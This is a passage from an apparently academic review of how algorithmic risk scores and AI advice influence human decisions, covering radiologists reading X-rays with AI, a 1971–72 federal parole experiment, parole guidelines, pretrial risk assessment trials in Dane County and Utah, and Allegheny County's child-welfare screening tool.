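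Doctors also make errors when they give accurate advice too little weight, though these errors are harder to see than a cancer missed after false reassurance. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. Professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients and gave a probability for each of several findings, such as pneumonia or a rib fracture. They worked with or without an AI's probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The research first appeared in 2023, so it concerns an earlier generation of medical AI.

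The clinical history improved the radiologists' performance on average, but the AI's probabilities did not. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) calls automation neglect. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own readings, although both were based largely on the same image.

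Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and estimates a 40% chance that the patient has it. The AI's estimate is also 40%, based on the same shadow, so it adds no information and her estimate should stay at 40%. If she treats the two estimates as separate evidence, she counts the shadow twice and arrives at 80%. If she also gives the AI's evidence only half its proper weight, she arrives at 62%, so the second mistake partly corrects the first.

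Now suppose the radiologist has noticed nothing and starts from 10%, while the AI has detected a faint sign that she missed and gives 40%. This time the AI's evidence is new, and she should move to 40%. If she gives it half weight, she moves only to about 21%. Telling doctors to trust the tool more would help in this second case but make matters worse in the first. They would need to know whether the AI had detected something they had missed. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless doctors can overcome these mistakes, a hospital should usually assign a case either to a radiologist or to the AI, rather than to a radiologist with AI advice.

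Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed data from 227 radiologists and 324 patients. He converted each probability the radiologists gave into a yes or no, using a 50% cutoff, and counted it as correct if it matched the view of five expert radiologists. Accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it, or about 5% fewer errors. The AI may not account for the whole difference, because most of the radiologists read different patients with and without it, and 35 saw its predictions only on a second look at the same cases.

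Martin found that among radiologists with similar calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy), those who were less accurate alone improved more with the AI, because they had more errors to correct. A radiologist who is right 90% of the time is well calibrated if they are also 90% sure on average. Among equally accurate radiologists, the better calibrated gained more from the AI, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation of calibration.

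Expertise therefore has at least two relevant parts: skill at reading images, which reduces the need for advice, and knowledge of how often one is wrong, which helps in deciding when to take it. A highly skilled doctor may lack that knowledge. These are associations, as Martin did not change anyone's skill or confidence. The two traits also explain little of the variation, since the gain varied across patients with a standard deviation of more than nine points.

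Doctors may come to use a tool more as they get to know it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They might have learned that the tool was usually right, or they might have stopped checking it so carefully. Patient mortality did not change, which gives no sign of harm, but mortality is too blunt a measure to show which explanation is correct. The study was not an experiment with fixed cases, and the scans may also have changed over the two years.

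### Agreement on a shared error

Agreement among radiologists is a poor sign of quality on its own, because they can agree more often when more of them make the same mistake. In the aneurysm experiment, inexperienced readers working without the AI correctly called 63% of the falsely marked cases unremarkable. When they saw the AI's false findings, that share fell to 23%. If each rate were the same for every scan, two such readers would agree on whether a scan was unremarkable about 54% of the time without the AI and about 64% of the time with it.

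The mammography results allow a similar calculation. Two inexperienced readers given a correct suggestion would both choose the correct category about 64% of the time. Given a wrong suggestion, they would agree up to 68% of the time, if every reader who erred had chosen the suggested category. No one could therefore tell from the agreement rate alone whether the suggestions were right.

When two readers see the same falsely reassuring suggestion, the second is less likely to catch the first one's errors. If two inexperienced readers each miss a problem half the time, independently, both will miss it in 25% of cases. If the suggestion raises each one's chance of missing it to 80%, both will miss it in 64% of cases. If only one of them sees the suggestion, both will miss it in 40% of cases.

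People who use the same tool can still disagree. In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, some radiologists rejected about half the clots that the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them.

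## A trial in real federal parole cases, 1971–1972

Five months after the conference exercise, researchers on the same project began a trial in real cases before the federal parole board. From November 1971 to June 1972, they put an experience table in some prisoners' files but not in others, then compared the board members' estimates, decisions and votes.

### A table the board would accept

The board wanted its longer table to take account of a man's conduct in prison and his plans for release. The researchers also had a technical reason to replace form 61B. Gottfredson and colleagues had come to think that, with case files as poor as the board's, adding up favourable items might predict better in practice than a weighted formula, because a weighted formula is fitted partly to errors in the files used to build it.

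The researchers looked for items associated with success among 255 men who had left prison on parole in fiscal year 1968. They then dropped any item whose association with success was not in the same direction among 60 men from 1966. Twenty items remained, each worth one point. Five concerned the type of offence, seven concerned earlier sentences and time in custody, and two concerned employment. Four covered custody level, escapes, prison punishments and time in a mental hospital. The last two were whether the man planned to live with his wife or children and whether he had found a parole adviser.

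The score's correlation with parole outcome was .53 in the 1968 sample and .44 in the 1966 sample, compared with .31 for form 61B. The .53 and .44 figures are probably too high, because the researchers used both samples to choose the items.

A line fitted to the two samples converted a man's points into a percentage chance of success. The chance was 9% with no points and rose by a little over five percentage points per point, to 62% at 10 points and 98% at 17 or more.

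The car thief from the earlier example would score zero on the first four items, which give a point each for having no car theft convictions, for certain offences other than car theft, for an offence that is not against property, and for a victimless offence. A man convicted of homicide, with no car thefts on his record, would get three of those points. If the two men were otherwise identical, the killer's predicted chance of success would be about 16 percentage points higher, but few boards would release him sooner.

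The table also counted missing information as favourable on three items, two about employment and one about custody level, so an incomplete file could raise a man's prediction by up to 16 points.

### Four groups of cases

The trial covered adult men who were up for parole. Prisons issued identification numbers in sequence, so the last digit of a man's number had nothing to do with his record. The researchers picked four digits and gave each group the cases of men whose numbers ended in one of them.

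| Group | Experience table in the file | Response form | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: table and form | Yes | Yes | 575 |
| B: form only | No | Yes | 477 |
| C: neither | No | No | 956 |
| D: table only | Yes | No | 173 |

On the response form, each member estimated the prisoner's chance of success, recommended a decision and, at first, rated how hard the decision was. Members sealed the form in an envelope before passing the file to a colleague. Group C cases followed the usual procedure. The researchers added Group D in March 1972 to test the table's effect when members did not have to fill in a form.

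### How members' estimates changed

Members who saw the table gave estimates closer to its score. The correlation between their estimates and the score was .74, compared with .53 for members who had only the form. The average distance between estimate and score fell about 28%, from 17.25 percentage points to 12.46.

The average estimate did not rise, however. The score averaged about 70% in both groups, while members' estimates averaged 60.5% with the table and 60.9% without it. If members with the table had moved 28% of the way toward the score, both when it was higher than their own estimate and when it was lower, their average would have risen by nearly three points.

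The published averages show roughly where the movement happened. In the table below, the shortfall is how far estimates fell below the score, and the excess is how far they rose above it, both averaged over all estimates. The shortfall plus the excess equals the average distance between estimate and score, and the shortfall minus the excess equals the average score minus the average estimate.

| | Form only | Table and form |
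|---|---|---|
| Share of estimates below the score | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Share of estimates above the score | 27.2% | 20.5% |
| Shortfall | 13.7 points | 11.0 points |
| Excess | 3.5 points | 1.4 points |

With the table, the shortfall was about 20% smaller and the excess was about 60% smaller. This fits Gottfredson and colleagues' conclusion that the table mainly influenced members when the score was lower than they expected. Most members started below the score and moved up only a little, while the few who started above it moved down much further, so the two movements almost cancelled out.

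Some of this closeness may come from the wording of the forms. On the Group B form, members gave their impression of the prisoner's chances. On the Group A form, they were told that the score might seem too high, too low or about right, and were asked to adjust it. The Group A members were therefore starting from the displayed number, which is how Tversky and Kahneman thought anchoring worked.

The researchers thought members were more pessimistic than past results justified, but the table's estimates of success may have been too high for the men in the trial. The table was based on men the board had paroled, whereas the trial also included men it would refuse. If the board had any skill at picking good risks, the men it refused would do worse than the table predicted. The table also fitted its small samples too closely and gave points for missing information. Members who stayed near 60%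 when the table gave 70% may therefore have been right. Only the prisoners' later records could settle the question, and the researchers planned to make that comparison once they had them.

### Asking for an estimate changed decisions

Time held was shorter for men with better scores in every group, but the relationship was weakest in ordinary cases:

| | A: table and form | B: form only | C: neither | D: table only |
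|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of score with time held | −.30 | −.29 | −.18 | −.35 |
| Mean time held, all cases (months) | 9.2 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| Low scores, 1–7 points | 11.4 | 12.3 | 8.8 | 12.9 |
| Middle scores, 8–16 points | 9.6 | 8.2 | 7.5 | 8.3 |
| High scores, 17–20 points | 4.2 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

In Group B, members estimated each man's risk without seeing his score, which the researchers calculated afterwards. Their decisions followed the score about as closely as those of members who had seen it, so asking for an estimate was enough to produce the stronger correlation. With only Groups A and C, the trial would have seemed to show that the experience table was entirely responsible.

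The table also strengthened the correlation in Group D, which had no form. If the table and the form had separate effects, Group A, which had both, should have had the strongest correlation, but it did not. The most likely explanation is that the table and the form both reminded members to think about risk. The difference between Group D (−.35) and Group B (−.29) could easily be chance, because Group D had only 173 cases.

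The strongest correlation between the score and time held was a modest −.35, which means that the score accounts for about 12% of the variation. The rest reflects the offence, the sentence, conduct in prison and everything else members considered.

The researchers had expected the table to shorten time held, because its predictions were usually more favourable than the members' own. Instead, mean time held was between 1.1 and 1.9 months longer in the three groups with a table or a form. The increase in Group D, 1.2 months, is less than twice its standard error and might be due to chance, but the increases in Groups A and B are harder to attribute to chance. Thinking about risk seems to have made members more cautious about most prisoners. Only men with the best scores served less time when members saw the table, and that difference, about half a month, could easily be due to chance.

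These figures understate how long some men waited for release. A member could schedule a case to be reconsidered after a set number of months, and the trial counted only the months until that review.

The table made no clear difference to whether the board granted parole at that hearing. The correlation between the score and this yes-or-no decision was between .12 and .21 in all four groups. The table also didn't make decisions feel easier, as members rated their difficulty at an average of 14.2 with the table and 14.5 with the form alone, on a scale from 0 to 40. Some members found the difficulty question confusing, and the researchers dropped it in March 1972.

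### Closer estimates but as many split votes

More than one member considered each case, so the researchers could measure how much members disagreed. During the trial, they compared pairs of members who had estimated the same man's chance of success. The two estimates differed by an average of 16.15 points in 87 pairs without the table and 12.96 points in 165 pairs with it. If estimates follow a normal curve, their standard deviation was about 14 points without the table and 11.5 with it.

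Members' votes did not become more alike:

| | A: table and form | B: form only | C: neither | D: table only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions counted | 346 | 303 | 389 | 174 |
| Split votes | 71 | 50 | 62 | 27 |
| Share split | 21% | 17% | 16% | 16% |

This is stronger evidence than the conference exercise gave. With the groups combined, 18.8% of votes split when the table was in the file and 16.2% when it was not. The 95% confidence interval for the table's effect runs from a decrease of about 2 percentage points in split votes to an increase of about 7. The table therefore probably didn't prevent many split votes, though it may have prevented a few.

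A count of split votes, however, does not show how far apart two members' release dates were. According to Gottfredson and colleagues, the person who had held the hearing discussed the file further with other members before the vote, so the count may also miss some disagreements that were settled in those discussions.

Two factors in the earlier model of spread may explain why closer estimates did not produce closer votes. First, members also disagreed about severity, which a prediction cannot change. Second, the table seems to have made risk matter more. Men with low scores served 4.2 months longer than men with high scores in ordinary cases, but 7.2 months longer with the table and the form. If members' estimates became 20% closer but each percentage point of expected success changed time held by 25% more, the two effects would cancel (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), and disagreement about risk would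 cause as much disagreement about release dates as before.

### How far to trust the comparisons

In 272 cases, staff failed to include the required table or forms. Most of these omissions were in Group B, and many happened over the Christmas holidays, when people unfamiliar with the project filled in for absent colleagues. The researchers moved these cases into Group C, where they made up more than a quarter of the total. Moving cases after assignment can undo the benefit of randomization, because mishandled cases may differ from the others. The researchers checked and found no significant difference in average score, average time held or the correlation between the two.

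The check is fairly reassuring. The moved cases could explain the whole difference in time held between Groups B and C only if they averaged about 4.5 months, compared with 8.5 for the rest of Group C. The researchers would almost certainly have noticed a difference that large. A modern analysis would still keep every case in the group its number assigned it to.

Group D began four months after the others. If the board became stricter in the spring of 1972, Group D would show longer times for that reason alone. Comparing it only with Group C cases from the same months would have removed this problem, but the researchers compared it with the whole of Group C.

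Members also knew which cases belonged to the study, because staff labelled the folders in Groups A, B and D, and the form in Group B was marked in capital letters as a control case. Time held rose in all three groups. Members may have been more careful because someone was watching, regardless of what was on the form or table. The researchers recognised this possibility and suggested checking whether the stronger link between score and decision would last if the board used the table regularly.

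The same few members decided cases in every group. After seeing dozens of tables, a member would have some idea of the score for a file without a table, much as Green and Chen's participants learned from the model. This would make decisions in Groups B and C more like those in the groups with the table, so the trial may have underestimated the table's effect.

Finally, the significance tests treated each member's estimate as independent, although the 1,209 estimates in Group A came from only 575 cases. This matters little for the main result, because the difference between correlations of .74 and .53 would be nearly six times its standard error even if each case had counted only once. But the estimates came from eight board members, so one or two with unusual habits could have influenced every comparison.

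### A true score or none

Each prisoner's file in the trial contained either his true score or no score. The trial therefore shows what happened when the board received the table, but not how much longer it would have held the same man if his score had been lower.

These two effects can be very different. A score that influences people strongly may change their decisions little when it agrees with what they already think, as with the real and false COMPAS scores.

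The correlations have the same limitation, since members tend to hold men with poor records longer whether or not they see a score. The difference between Groups A and B shows only how much the table added to what members had already learned from the file. In the earlier model's notation, swapping the score on one man's file changes time held by bw months per percentage point. If members' own estimates rise by β points for every point of the true score, then showing true scores adds only bw(1 − β) months per point. When β is 0.5, comparing Groups A and B would show only half of the score's influence, even with perfect data.

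### From a score to an expected term

The board next stated how many months a given score should mean. Its chairman, Maurice Sigler, explained why in a January 1973 speech that Gottfredson and colleagues reprint. He said that boards told the public they considered the offence, prior record, work history and many other things, but did not know how much weight they gave each. Without an explicit policy, he said, decision-makers "tend to function as rugged individualists".

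To find out what the policy was in practice, the researchers had members rate young offenders' cases on four scales as they decided each one. At first hearings, the ratings of how serious the offence was and how likely the man was to succeed on parole predicted the decision fairly well. At later hearings, his conduct in prison mattered most.

The researchers used these findings to build guidelines in the form of a grid, with six levels of offence severity down one side and four categories of risk across the top. Each cell gave a range of months to serve, based on the board's decisions over the previous two years. The score that placed a man in a risk category became known as the Salient Factor Score, and Beck and Hoffman's *Reliability in Guideline Application* describes it as still serving that purpose in the early 1980s. Under one version of the adult guidelines, a car thief with a very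 good score could expect to serve 12 to 16 months, while a man with a poor score and a very serious offence, such as extortion, could expect 55 to 65 months.

The board began using the guidelines in October 1972 in a pilot project at five prisons in the northeast, which held about a fifth of its cases. Panels of two hearing examiners rated each case, looked up the range and recommended a term. They could go outside the range if they gave the reason in writing. Every six months, the board was to review its recent decisions, and it could vote to change any cell.

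A grid like this can reduce disagreement where a score alone does not, because it also sets a range of months for a given risk. The five board members in the earlier example chose 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24 months for the same prisoner. If a grid gives a range of 12 to 16 months and each member moves to the nearest figure within it, their decisions become 12, 12, 12, 16 and 16, and the standard deviation falls from about 8.5 months to about 2.

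How well this works depends on how often people depart from the range. If the harshest member writes down a reason and stays at 24 months, the standard deviation is 4.7 months, more than twice as large. Having to give a reason makes departing from the range more trouble and lets others see whether the departures form a pattern.

Closer agreement on prison terms doesn't make them just. Gottfredson and colleagues distinguish fairness, which means treating similar people alike, from justice, which requires a standard outside the comparison. Because the ranges came from past decisions, a board that had always held car thieves too long would still do so, and more consistently.

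### Evidence on disparity

In *Parole Board Decision Making*, Michael Gottfredson (1979) tested whether a small national board evened out differences between judges' sentences without a grid, using data on 2,833 adults who left federal prisons between 1970 and 1972, before the guidelines. The standard deviation was about 49 months for their sentences and 22 months for the time they served. This drop doesn't by itself show that the board evened out the differences, because the average also fell, from 52.4 months to 27.3. If everyone had served exactly half their sentence, the standard deviation would have halved, but people with longer sentences would still have served proportionately more time.

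Gottfredson therefore divided the standard deviation by the mean, and this ratio fell only from .93 to .80. The offence and prior record explained about 40% of the variation in sentences and slightly less of the variation in time served, so the board had not tied punishment more closely to either. Time served had a correlation of .85 with the judge's sentence, partly because the law required many prisoners to serve a third of their sentence before they could be paroled. But even among 746 men whom the board could parole earlier, he found no sign that it reduced disparity.

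He also compared men with similar offences and records, and the ratio hardly changed in five of the seven groups. The largest fall, from .35 to .21, was for men who had broken the military draft law.

All of these men left prison under the old system, so the study cannot show whether the guidelines worked. It does show that having a few people make the decisions was not enough. Gottfredson concluded that reviewing sentences was unlikely to reduce disparity much unless the reviewers had explicit guidelines and a way to make sure people used them.

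By then the federal board had adopted its guidelines for all cases, and the idea was spreading. *Classification for Parole Decision Policy* (Gottfredson, Cosgrove and colleagues, 1978) describes work on guidelines with seven state authorities, including those of New Jersey and Washington.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, later found that the federal guidelines had not made decisions uniform. In preliminary findings, GAO (1981) reported that decisions were inconsistent within and between regional offices because examiners interpreted the guidelines differently and had too little training in them. The final report, *Federal Parole Practices* (GAO, 1982), identified errors in 182 cases, only 11 of which the parole authorities had found and corrected.

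Many of the difficulties arose before examiners consulted the grid. In a sample of 342 prisoners, 42% of the reports written for the sentencing judge lacked details that examiners needed to apply the guidelines properly. Examiners could also consider facts in the file that made the offence worse than the conviction suggested. Two examiners who agreed on the term for each cell could still put the same man in different cells, because they had to judge for themselves how serious his offence was.

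GAO did not measure how much examiners would have disagreed without the guidelines, so the guidelines may still have reduced disagreement a lot. A similar reform for judges provides better evidence of a change over time. From 1987, federal sentencing guidelines gave judges a range of months for each combination of offence and criminal history. Anderson, Kling and Stith compared the average sentences that different judges gave to similar sets of cases. The expected difference between two typical judges fell from about 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87 to about 11%, or 3.9 months, in 1988–93. The drop was smaller in months than in percentage terms because average sentences had become longer.

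These figures are for the sentences judges announced, not the time people served. Anderson and colleagues did not measure the effect of parole before the reform, when release dates still depended partly on the parole guidelines. If those guidelines were already reducing the differences between judges, the reform reduced differences in time served by less than it reduced differences in sentences.

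## Evidence from present-day courts and child protection

In 2017, Dane County, Wisconsin, began an experiment much like the parole board's. Court staff showed the judge a risk assessment for some arrested people and withheld it for others, depending on the last digit of the case number.

The tool was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use to decide whether to release people before trial. It uses a person's age and eight facts about their criminal history to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime. It also flags a raised risk of violent crime. Local rules turn these results into a recommendation. In Dane County this is either a signature bond, which requires only a signed promise to return to court, or cash bail, which the person must deposit before release. A court commissioner, whom most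 papers on the experiment call the judge, decides at a hearing soon after the arrest.

### The trial in Dane County

In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived. For even-numbered cases, staff gave the judge a printout with the scores, the facts behind them and the recommendation. For odd-numbered cases, they calculated the PSA but did not show it to the judge. The researchers therefore know how often the judge's decisions matched recommendations the judge had not seen.

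The analysis covers 1,891 cases from the first year, counting each person once. The judge gave a signature bond in 705 of the 943 cases without the PSA and in 705 of the 948 with it, so showing the PSA barely changed the average decision.

That average hides two opposite changes. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, separate the cases by what the PSA recommended. Their counts give these rates:

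| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail imposed when the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail imposed when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail imposed, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Judges who saw the PSA imposed cash bail more often when it recommended cash bail and less often when it did not. The two changes cancelled out, much as the changes for poor and affluent defendants did in the sentencing experiment.

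Decisions matched the PSA in 75.5% of cases when judges saw it and about 70% when they did not, so most of the matching decisions would have been the same anyway. The PSA's influence is the rise of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), a net change of about one decision in 18. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70% of the time, but in these counts 70% is the match rate when judges had not seen it.

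A hearing described by PBS Wisconsin shows how a recommendation can matter in a close case. A man with three pending misdemeanour cases had missed a court date. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash bail, and the defence asked for a signature bond. The official called it "a close call" and followed the PSA's recommendation of a signature bond.

### Measuring errors when some outcomes are invisible

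The county wanted better decisions, and Ben-Michael and colleagues assess this by counting two kinds of error: demanding cash from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, and giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime. The first kind is hard to count because nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

Random assignment makes it possible to compare the number of errors in the two groups without knowing the total in either, because both should contain the same share of people who would come to court on a signature bond. Per 1,000 cases, judges without the PSA gave signature bonds to about 516 people who then came to court, and judges with it gave them to about 511. Judges with the PSA must therefore have demanded cash from about five or six more people who would have come to court on a signature bond.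 They also gave signature bonds to about two more people who missed court, making a total of about eight more errors per 1,000 cases.

This difference is far too small to distinguish from chance, and Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant change in errors. But the margin of error in this simple calculation is about 74 per 1,000 in either direction. Suppose the PSA changed 56 decisions per 1,000 and 60% of those changes were correct. It would then prevent 33.6 errors and cause 22.4, a net reduction of about 11 errors per 1,000 decisions, which the trial could not have detected.

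Following every PSA recommendation would probably have led to worse decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone made significantly more errors than the judge about missed court dates and violent crime. It tended to recommend cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble.

### The final results

The 2020 analysis used early data. The final report covers cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, summarise it. They found modest but statistically significant changes in decisions. For people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, the changes were larger than the overall average suggests:

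| Decision for people scoring 5 | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Higher cash bail | 23% | 25% |

Most of the people who lost a signature bond at this score therefore faced low cash bail, not a high one.

The changes in decisions made no detectable difference to crime, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended, or racial fairness. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (Jiang, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) reports counts from a larger sample, which allow a much more precise estimate. Among 4,445 first cases, 31.7% of people committed a new offence when the judge had the PSA and 29.2% when the judge did not. The 95% confidence interval for the PSA's effect runs from a fall of about 0.2 percentage points to a rise of about 5.2, so a large reduction in crime is very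 unlikely.

Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is that the PSA did not separate risky people from safe ones very well in Dane County. Among people who were released before their cases ended, those with high scores for risk of missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores. A judge could reasonably have given such a score little weight.

The other explanation is that bail itself changed few people's behaviour. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. At a score of 5, the PSA moved 13 people in every 100 from a signature bond to cash bail. If 5% of those 13 responded, the change would prevent fewer than one offence per 100 people. The score could therefore influence bail decisions without visibly affecting crime.

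A December 2019 memo, Clark-Bernhardt's *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that county staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020, four years before the final report on these results.

### The same tool in Utah

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trial in four Utah counties, with 9,855 first arrests. Judges decided online, without a hearing, using the charges, a police officer's short sworn statement and any criminal history they chose to look up. For a random half of defendants, they also saw the PSA.

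The published counts and percentages allow a comparison with Dane County:

| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation, without the PSA | 70% | 42% |
| Decision matched the recommendation, with the PSA | 76% | 48% |
| No cash bail, without the PSA | 74.8% | 18.3% |
| No cash bail, with the PSA | 74.4% | 23.6% |

Showing judges the PSA increased the share of decisions that matched its recommendation by about six percentage points in both Utah and Dane County. In Utah, decisions also became more lenient on average, because judges there were much harsher than the PSA and most of the changed decisions went from cash bail to release without it. In Dane County, judges were harsher than the PSA in some cases and more lenient in others, and the changes offset each other.

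An increase of 5.3 percentage points is small compared with how much decisions could have changed, since even when they had the PSA, Utah judges imposed cash bail against its recommendation in 46% of all cases. But the increase also means that about 29% more people avoided cash bail, a difference much too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size.

### A hotline that displayed the wrong scores

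Like the parole trial, the PSA trials displayed either the correct score or none, so they cannot show the effect of giving the same person a different score. Deliberately giving false scores to staff who decide whether to investigate suspected child abuse would be hard to justify, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caused such staff to see false scores.

Allegheny County's child welfare hotline began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The tool estimates each child's risk of removal from home and the risk of another call about the child, then converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20. Call workers see the highest score across all children in the case, then decide whether to send someone to investigate. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the case also carries a flag, and a worker who doesn't want to investigate needs a supervisor's approval.

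The tool received some incorrect data, often because database queries returned zeros. The displayed score was usually right or close, but sometimes it was too low or too high as a result. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores that workers saw.

The researchers first compared cases with the same displayed score and found that workers did not simply follow it. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. They had evidently noticed signs of danger that the displayed score missed. After investigating, the county offered services to more than half of the families in this range whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

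De-Arteaga and colleagues then looked at all the cases that should have been flagged. This comparison is closer to the identical-case design because the correct assessments were similarly high while the displayed scores varied. Workers investigated these cases at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed score for removal was more than 12 points too low.

Workers also resisted some scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases that displayed a flag, but only 57% of those where the flag appeared by mistake. Workers still had the caller's account and the county's records, including facts that the tool had read as zero, and many had learned to assess cases before the tool arrived.

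### What the follow-up added

A longer analysis with the same main title, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, makes the findings harder to interpret because it shows that the fault did not affect cases at random. Among cases with the same correct score, the odds that workers would investigate were about 70% higher when the displayed score was too low, which would raise a 50% chance of investigation to about 63%.

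A low displayed score is unlikely to have made workers more worried, so the fault probably produced low scores for families who were in more danger than even the correct score indicated. These families were also much more likely to need services once investigated. The displayed score may still have reassured workers somewhat but been outweighed by other signs of danger. The comparison can therefore show that workers did not follow the score blindly, but not how many investigations a falsely low score prevented.

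The evidence on mistaken flags is even weaker. The follow-up identifies only 41 cases in which a flag was displayed in error. Workers seemed more likely to investigate these than similar cases, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Both patterns suggest that the flag led workers to investigate unnecessarily, but neither met the researchers' standard for statistical significance. Workers also needed a supervisor's approval to override the flag, so any effect could come from that extra step instead of the number.

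The tool as a whole appears to have had a larger effect than the individual errors suggest. Using 23,626 calls from before and after its introduction, the follow-up gives these investigation rates:

| Correct assessment | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| High enough for a flag | 65% | 77% |
| Not high enough for a flag | 61% | 49% |

The gap between the two groups grew from 4 to 28 percentage points. The rates depend on how the researchers selected cases. The overall investigation rate was about 45% both before and after in the 2020 paper, but 63% before and 57% after in the follow-up. In both analyses, investigations shifted towards cases the tool rated high risk. A before-and-after comparison cannot exclude other causes, although investigation rates at each score had been similar in 2015 and the first part of 2016.

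Workers investigated high-risk cases more often even when the fault hid the flag, though many of those cases still displayed a fairly high score. Fogliato and colleagues also suggest that introducing the tool may have made workers pay more attention to past signs of risk in the records. The forms in the parole trial may have had a similar effect.

The follow-up also compares the workers' decisions with what would have happened if the tool alone had selected the same number of cases for investigation. The tool would have selected 66% of cases involving Black children and 51% of the others. Workers using the tool investigated 62% and 53%, so they reduced the gap from 15 points to 9 by departing from its selections. The gap had also been 9 points before the tool was introduced.

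Bushway and others studied sentencing in Maryland using cases where officials had miscalculated the recommended sentence. According to Fogliato and colleagues' summary, judges gave lighter sentences for violent offences when the recommendation was mistakenly low, but tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high. These were recommended sentences, not risk scores, but the results show that an official number can influence real decisions more in one direction than the other.

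### Cases on either side of a cut-off

Researchers can also use risk categories to separate the effect of a displayed score from the effect of the person's record. Suppose a tool labels anyone with 50 or more points out of 100 "high risk". People with 49 and 50 points have almost the same predicted risk, but the judge sees "moderate" for one and "high" for the other. If judges detain 30% of the people just below the cutoff and 38% of those just above it, the label probably explains most of the difference.

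Researchers call this a regression discontinuity design. They estimate how detention changes with the score on each side of the cut-off, then measure the jump there. This gives the effect of a high-risk label on people near the cut-off, but may be a poor guide to its effect on someone with 20 points.

The method assumes that nothing else relevant changes abruptly at the cut-off. The assumption fails if staff adjust borderline scores to get the label they want. If a rule also takes effect at the cut-off, such as mandatory supervisor approval, the jump combines the effects of the rule and the label.

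The assumption can also fail when a tool uses a few coarse facts. Fogliato and colleagues rejected this design for Allegheny County for that reason, since people with close totals on either side of a cut-off might still differ in ways that mattered to call workers. The same could happen with form 61B. Five years without an arrest adds 16 points at once, so the group with 63 points might contain many more men with that record than the group with 62.

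An average effect can also hide differences in how judges use a label. Ben-Michael and colleagues list Albright's 2019 study of Kentucky bail decisions among research that uses score cut-offs or the staged introduction of tools. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, the study found that the gap in incarceration between black and white defendants widened after Kentucky introduced its tool. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often. Judges also overrode low and moderate ratings more often when the defendant was black, so the same favourable rating helped black defendants less.

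### When judges override a score

Virginia introduced a risk assessment instrument for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account of a study by Stevenson and Doleac, judges often overrode the instrument's recommendations, and an offender's age, marital status and employment predicted when judges would be more lenient. Judges also gave black offenders longer sentences than the recommendations implied, which may reflect racial bias.

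Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation to keep someone out of prison. Fewer people would have gone to prison, sentences would have been shorter, and reoffending would have risen slightly. They assumed that the people judges imprisoned would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges had noticed real signs of danger that the score left out, reoffending would have risen more than they estimated.

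The instrument's influence on judges faded with time, whereas the radiologists came to reject fewer of the AI's suggestions. One possible reason for the difference is that a radiologist can recheck a scan to see whether a clot is there, but a judge seldom learns whether a different sentence would have prevented a crime. Judges may also have lost interest once the instrument was no longer new. In Allegheny County, by contrast, the increase in investigations of high-risk cases lasted throughout the 17 months studied, perhaps because ignoring a flag required a supervisor's approval.

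Judges who often override an algorithm may be rejecting good advice or correcting bad advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tried to determine which in a study of 62 bail judges. Courts assigned cases at random, so the judges faced similar defendants and the researchers could compare the outcomes of their decisions. Some judges made better decisions than the algorithm recommended.

The researchers then searched the case reports for facts that might explain the difference. The judges who did better were less likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had other aggravating circumstances. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this was a poor predictor of misconduct. Both groups used information beyond the score, but the judges who did better chose more useful information. With only 62 judges, these patterns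 are suggestive at best.

### Are the effects modest?

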